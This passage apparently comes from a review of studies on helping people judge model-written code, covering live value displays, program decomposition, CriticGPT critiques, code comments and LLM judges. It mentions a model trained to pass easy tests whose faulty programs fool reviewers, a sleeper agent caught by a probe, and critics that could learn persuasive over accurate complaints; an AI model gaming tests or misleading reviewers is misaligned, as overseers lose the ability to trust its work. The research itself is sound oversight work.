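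Everyone did two tasks, with ten minutes and five model-written suggestions for each. One task was to find the most common pair of adjacent letters in a string, choosing the alphabetically first pair if there was a tie. None of its five suggestions was correct. The other was to compute statistics from a table about dogs, and two of its five suggestions were correct. For ground truth, the researchers checked each person's final code themselves, then compared the result with whether that person thought they had succeeded.

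| Failure | With live values (8 people) | Without (9 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Letter pairs: submitted a wrong program, believing it correct | 0 | 3 |
| Dog data: ran out of time before finishing the check | 0 | 3 |

Ferdowsi and colleagues call the failures on the letter task over-reliance and those on the dog task under-reliance. Neither difference is statistically significant. If the display had no effect, three failures would all fall in the same group about 21% of the time. One person failed both tasks, so five of the nine people without the display failed at least once, compared with none of the eight who had it. A split that uneven would occur by chance about 3% of the time, but this is weak evidence because the calculation combines two kinds of failure and was done after the results were known.

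The letter task shows how the display could help. In the string "cdcdabab", the pairs "cd" and "ab" both occur twice, and the right answer is "ab". A program that keeps the first pair to reach the highest count prints "cd", which looks plausible. The tie is easy to see in the table of counts that the program builds. Five of the eight people with the display found the fault by looking at such intermediate values, compared with only one person without it.

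The display helps only if the input triggers the fault. The researchers had supplied an input with a tie, but the APPS reviewers had to think of their own inputs and mostly chose easy ones. If a reviewer ran the total-only ticket program on the queue "25 25 50 50", a live display would show the total rising from 25 to 100 and a correct "yes". To see the fault, the reviewer would still have to think of trying "25 50 50".

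### Dividing a program into steps

Three months before the APPS experiment, an overlapping team tried to make programs easier to repair (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024, *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*). They had GPT-4 write solutions to problems from APPS and CodeContests, discarded the solutions that passed every test, and sampled 30 problems from the rest. GPT-4 then rewrote each faulty solution as a set of smaller functions, each with a description of its subtask. This was meant to change how the program read but keep its bugs, so the researchers checked that the new version gave the same outputs as the original on test cases, and tried again if it didn't.

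To learn which divisions help, they measured how quickly people could repair a program. Their measure, "assistive value", adds up the quality of the program over the whole repair session:

$$\eta = \int_0^T \text{pass}(t)\,dt,$$

where $\text{pass}(t)$ is the share of tests that the program passes after $t$ minutes of work and $T$ is the length of the session. Suppose a program passes 40% of its tests at the start of an hour. If someone fixes it completely after 50 minutes, the value is $0.4 \times 50 + 1 \times 10 = 30$. If a clearer version lets them fix it after 20 minutes, the value is $0.4 \times 20 + 1 \times 40 = 48$.

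The researchers collected five pairs of divisions in which one had a much higher value than the other, along with people's comments on what had helped or hindered them. They put these examples in GPT-4's prompts. GPT-4 then criticised a first attempt at dividing a new program, revised it, and chose between the candidates.

Thirty Python programmers took part, 11 of them experts, including six olympiad medallists. The other 19 could solve medium problems on the practice site LeetCode but rarely hard ones. A repair counted as successful only if the program then passed every test.

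| Group | Repaired without help | Repaired with the divided program |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | 30.0% | 63.3% |
| Experts | 56.7% | 90.0% |

With help, the non-experts did slightly better than the experts did without it. They also reached an average test pass rate of 68% in 12 minutes, compared with 40 minutes for the original programs. Nearly all the benefit came on hard problems. Dividing the program made little difference on problems that non-experts could repair in under 25 minutes anyway.

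This is close to the readability experiment that the APPS study lacks, because people worked on clearer and less clear versions of programs that behaved the same way. The large gains make it more believable that the dense style of the trained model's programs hurt reviewers. But every program in this study was wrong and participants had to repair it, so they couldn't make the APPS reviewers' main mistake of approving a wrong program. Someone told to debug a program also has a reason to keep looking after a few tests pass, while a reviewer can stop and approve it. The study therefore shows that clear structure helps people fix faults, but only suggests that it helps them notice when a program has one.

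The results also suggest that simple measures of readability can be unreliable. Cyclomatic complexity correctly predicted which of two divisions of the same program helped people more only 48.4% of the time, which is no better than guessing. People who looked at both versions without repairing either were right 49.5% of the time, and GPT-4 with the examples was right 78.1% of the time. Asking reviewers which version looks easier may therefore reveal little about which one will help them.

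### Written critiques and inserted bugs

Someone who has missed a fault may recognise it once a critic points it out. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to read a programming question and an answer and comment on particular lines. In one example, a function that should open files only inside the folder "/safedir" checks whether the file's path starts with that text. CriticGPT pointed out that a path in a similarly named folder, such as "/safedir2", would pass the check.

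The answers came from ordinary requests to ChatGPT and had no test suites, so the researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into the code and describe each one as if they had found it in a review. To keep the bugs hard to find, they asked the contractors to confirm that a model critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts, although they did not strictly enforce this. Contractors then rated whether critiques by other people and by models had found the inserted bug.

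Experimenters can insert bugs to measure how well reviewers catch errors in code that has no tests. They can also check whether a reviewer found the right fault, because they know what the bug is. A held-out test shows only that a program fails, so a reviewer who rejects a wrong program for a mistaken reason still gets full credit.

Inserting a known bug gives up two important advantages of held-out tests. First, scoring can't be fully automated, because a person has to decide whether a critique describes the bug. Second, the experimenter knows about only one fault. If a critic reports another, a contractor must work out whether it is real, which is the same difficult judgment the experiment was meant to measure. Nobody has established that the original code was correct either, so removing the bug wouldn't provide a known-correct program for measuring how often reviewers reject good code.

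McAleese and colleagues also acknowledge that inserted bugs differ a good deal from models' natural errors, so they used a second set of programs in which a contractor had already noticed a natural error. These errors were generally easier for people to find. Since a person had caught every one, the set left out errors that get past reviewers, which are the ones that matter most in the APPS experiment.

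### Bugs found and bugs invented

CriticGPT found more of the inserted bugs than contractors did. The contractors reported a median of five years of Python experience, could run the code, and took about 50 minutes per critique. The APPS reviewers had ten minutes, but this result suggests that more time alone would not have let them catch everything. McAleese and colleagues attribute the contractors' lower score mainly to their making fewer comments, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular libraries, and lastly to the difficulty of the bugs.

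Longer critiques found more real bugs but also contained more invented ones and more trivial complaints. The researchers could adjust this balance without retraining the critic. They generated 28 versions of a critique and chose the one with the highest total of

$$\text{reward score} + \lambda \times \text{number of passages criticised}.$$

A critique's total is its score from a reward model plus a length bonus of $\lambda$ for each passage it critiques. Suppose the reward model gives 1.0 to a critique of two passages and 0.4 to a critique of five. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the totals are 1.2 and 0.9, so the shorter critique scores higher. With $\lambda = 0.3$, they are 1.6 and 1.9, so the longer one does. McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would be best for people rating code.

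Invented bugs matter most when the program is correct. If a critic makes four comments on a correct program and each has a 10% chance of describing a convincing but imaginary bug, the reviewer will see at least one such bug about 34% of the time ($1 - 0.9^4$). A reviewer who trusted the critic would approve fewer wrong programs but also reject many correct ones. The study did not measure this, because it collected ratings of critiques and no verdicts on whether the programs were correct.

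When contractors started from CriticGPT's comments, they often deleted some and less often added their own. Their critiques covered about as many serious problems as CriticGPT's alone and contained fewer invented bugs, though still more than critiques people wrote without help. Reviewers therefore seem better off editing a critic's comments than accepting them unchanged.

People also preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones, in 63% of comparisons on natural errors and more than 80% on inserted bugs. These preferences are weaker evidence than the count of bugs found, because style affects them. A critic trained on people's ratings could even repeat the problem in the APPS experiment by learning to write convincing complaints instead of accurate ones. The inserted bugs gave raters something definite to check, and critics trained without such bugs did much worse in automatic evaluations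 by GPT-4.

Another trial came closer to errors that had fooled a reviewer. McAleese and colleagues ran a critic on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a second contractor reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the second contractor agreed that the critic had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without critiques, a second contractor gave "flawless" answers a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time. The comparison is uneven because the critic had selected the answers in the 24% figure. A persuasive but mistaken critique could also have lowered some ratings. Most of the tasks did not involve code.

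### Comments that come with the code

The comments a model writes in its code change what a reviewer sees, even if nobody adds them as an aid. Li, Treude and Turel (2025), in *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, asked 173 programmers to each solve one of five LeetCode problems in JavaScript. After trying the problem alone, each participant received a ChatGPT solution and could use as much of it as they liked. Half the solutions came with comments and half without. The researchers measured adoption by how closely the participant's final program matched ChatGPT's.

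People copied more when the code had comments ($p = 0.027$), and there was no sign that experience changed this. But the amount people copied doesn't measure how accurately they judged the code. All the solutions were correct and passed LeetCode's tests, so copying more was a good decision and nobody could have been misled. The experiment therefore can't show whether comments help people recognise good code or make any code look more trustworthy.

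One of the mistakes in the live programming study suggests that the second possibility is real. A participant without the display chose a letter-pair program partly because of "reading the comments on what it was doing". According to the comment, the program resolved ties alphabetically, but the code below it did not. Researchers could test this properly by giving both correct and wrong programs accurate comments, false comments or no comments, then comparing how often reviewers approve each combination.

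### Model reviewers that reject correct code

A model can also give the reviewer a verdict of its own. Language models are fairly good at recognising contest programs that game their tests, but a reviewer also needs to know whether an honest attempt works. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models a task description with either a correct program or a version containing a known bug. The models could not run the code. They either gave only a verdict, or gave a verdict and then, if they rejected the program, explained the fault and wrote a corrected version. The results for the 164 HumanEval tasks were:

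| Model | Correct programs rejected: verdict only → with explanation and fix | Buggy programs accepted: verdict only → with explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% → 73.2% | 2.4% → 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% → 36.0% | 2.4% → 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% → 34.1% | 8.5% → 5.5% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% → 48.8% | 6.7% → 4.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% → 84.1% | 17.1% → 6.1% |

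Asking for more detail made every model stricter. For GPT-4o, it prevented four wrong approvals but caused 77 more wrong rejections, which raised its error rate from 14% to 37%. When models rejected correct programs, they claimed a general logic error in 48% of their explanations, often without an example that would show it. In another 14%, they added a requirement that the task didn't contain.

The ground truth here paired reference solutions with buggy versions, and some of the reference solutions may be wrong. Liu and colleagues found defects in 11% of HumanEval's reference solutions. If those defects remained in Jin and Chen's set, some rejections were justified, but these could explain only a small part of GPT-4o's 73.2%. The models tested were also not the strongest available in 2026, so newer ones may do better.

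In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) had eight models judge whether Java and Python functions were correct, using test suites as the ground truth. They first removed problems whose reference solution failed the tests or whose tests accepted an empty or trivial function. GPT-4-turbo was the best judge, yet it called 50% of the wrong functions correct.

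The type of bug may explain part of the difference. Jin and Chen mostly used short programs with one planted fault, while Crupi and colleagues used functions written by models and people, with whatever faults they contained. The models, tasks and prompts also differed, so the comparison can't show whether the type of bug mattered. But it suggests that a critic's success on inserted bugs may be a poor guide to how many natural errors it would miss.

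A reviewer can get more from an unreliable model by asking it to support any claim that a program is wrong with an input on which the program should fail. The reviewer can run that input and work out the right answer independently. For the total-only ticket program, "25 50 50" would prove the fault, and checking that queue takes much less effort than thinking of it. An invented bug would usually come with an input that the program handles correctly. Asking for an input wouldn't help when the model finds nothing, so it would reduce wrong rejections more than wrong approvals.

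### Programs trained to pass easy tests

None of the human experiments described here used programs from a model trained to pass easy tests. Wen and colleagues note in their APPS paper that most research on helping human evaluators had not tested its methods on misleading errors, and the earlier work on dividing programs lists this among its limitations.

Wen and colleagues tried only the activation probe on such programs. It had worked on the sleeper agent but did little better than chance here, so a warning based on it would have given reviewers almost no help in choosing which programs to examine more closely.

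The likely effect of the other aids depends on why reviewers approved the trained model's programs. If the main reason was the dense style, dividing the programs into clear functions should help. If training mostly selected for faults that appear only on harder inputs, a critic that suggests such inputs would help more. Showing live values would make each test more informative but would do little for reviewers who tested only easy cases.

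Researchers could test an aid by randomly assigning reviewers to judge programs from Wen's released trained model with or without it, then checking their verdicts against held-out tests. Reducing the reviewer false positive rate from 48% to 30% would undo the rise that followed training. An 80% chance of detecting that reduction would require about 110 wrong programs in each group, and more if only a few people reviewed them. The experiment would also need correct programs, to check that the aid didn't simply make reviewers reject more programs overall.
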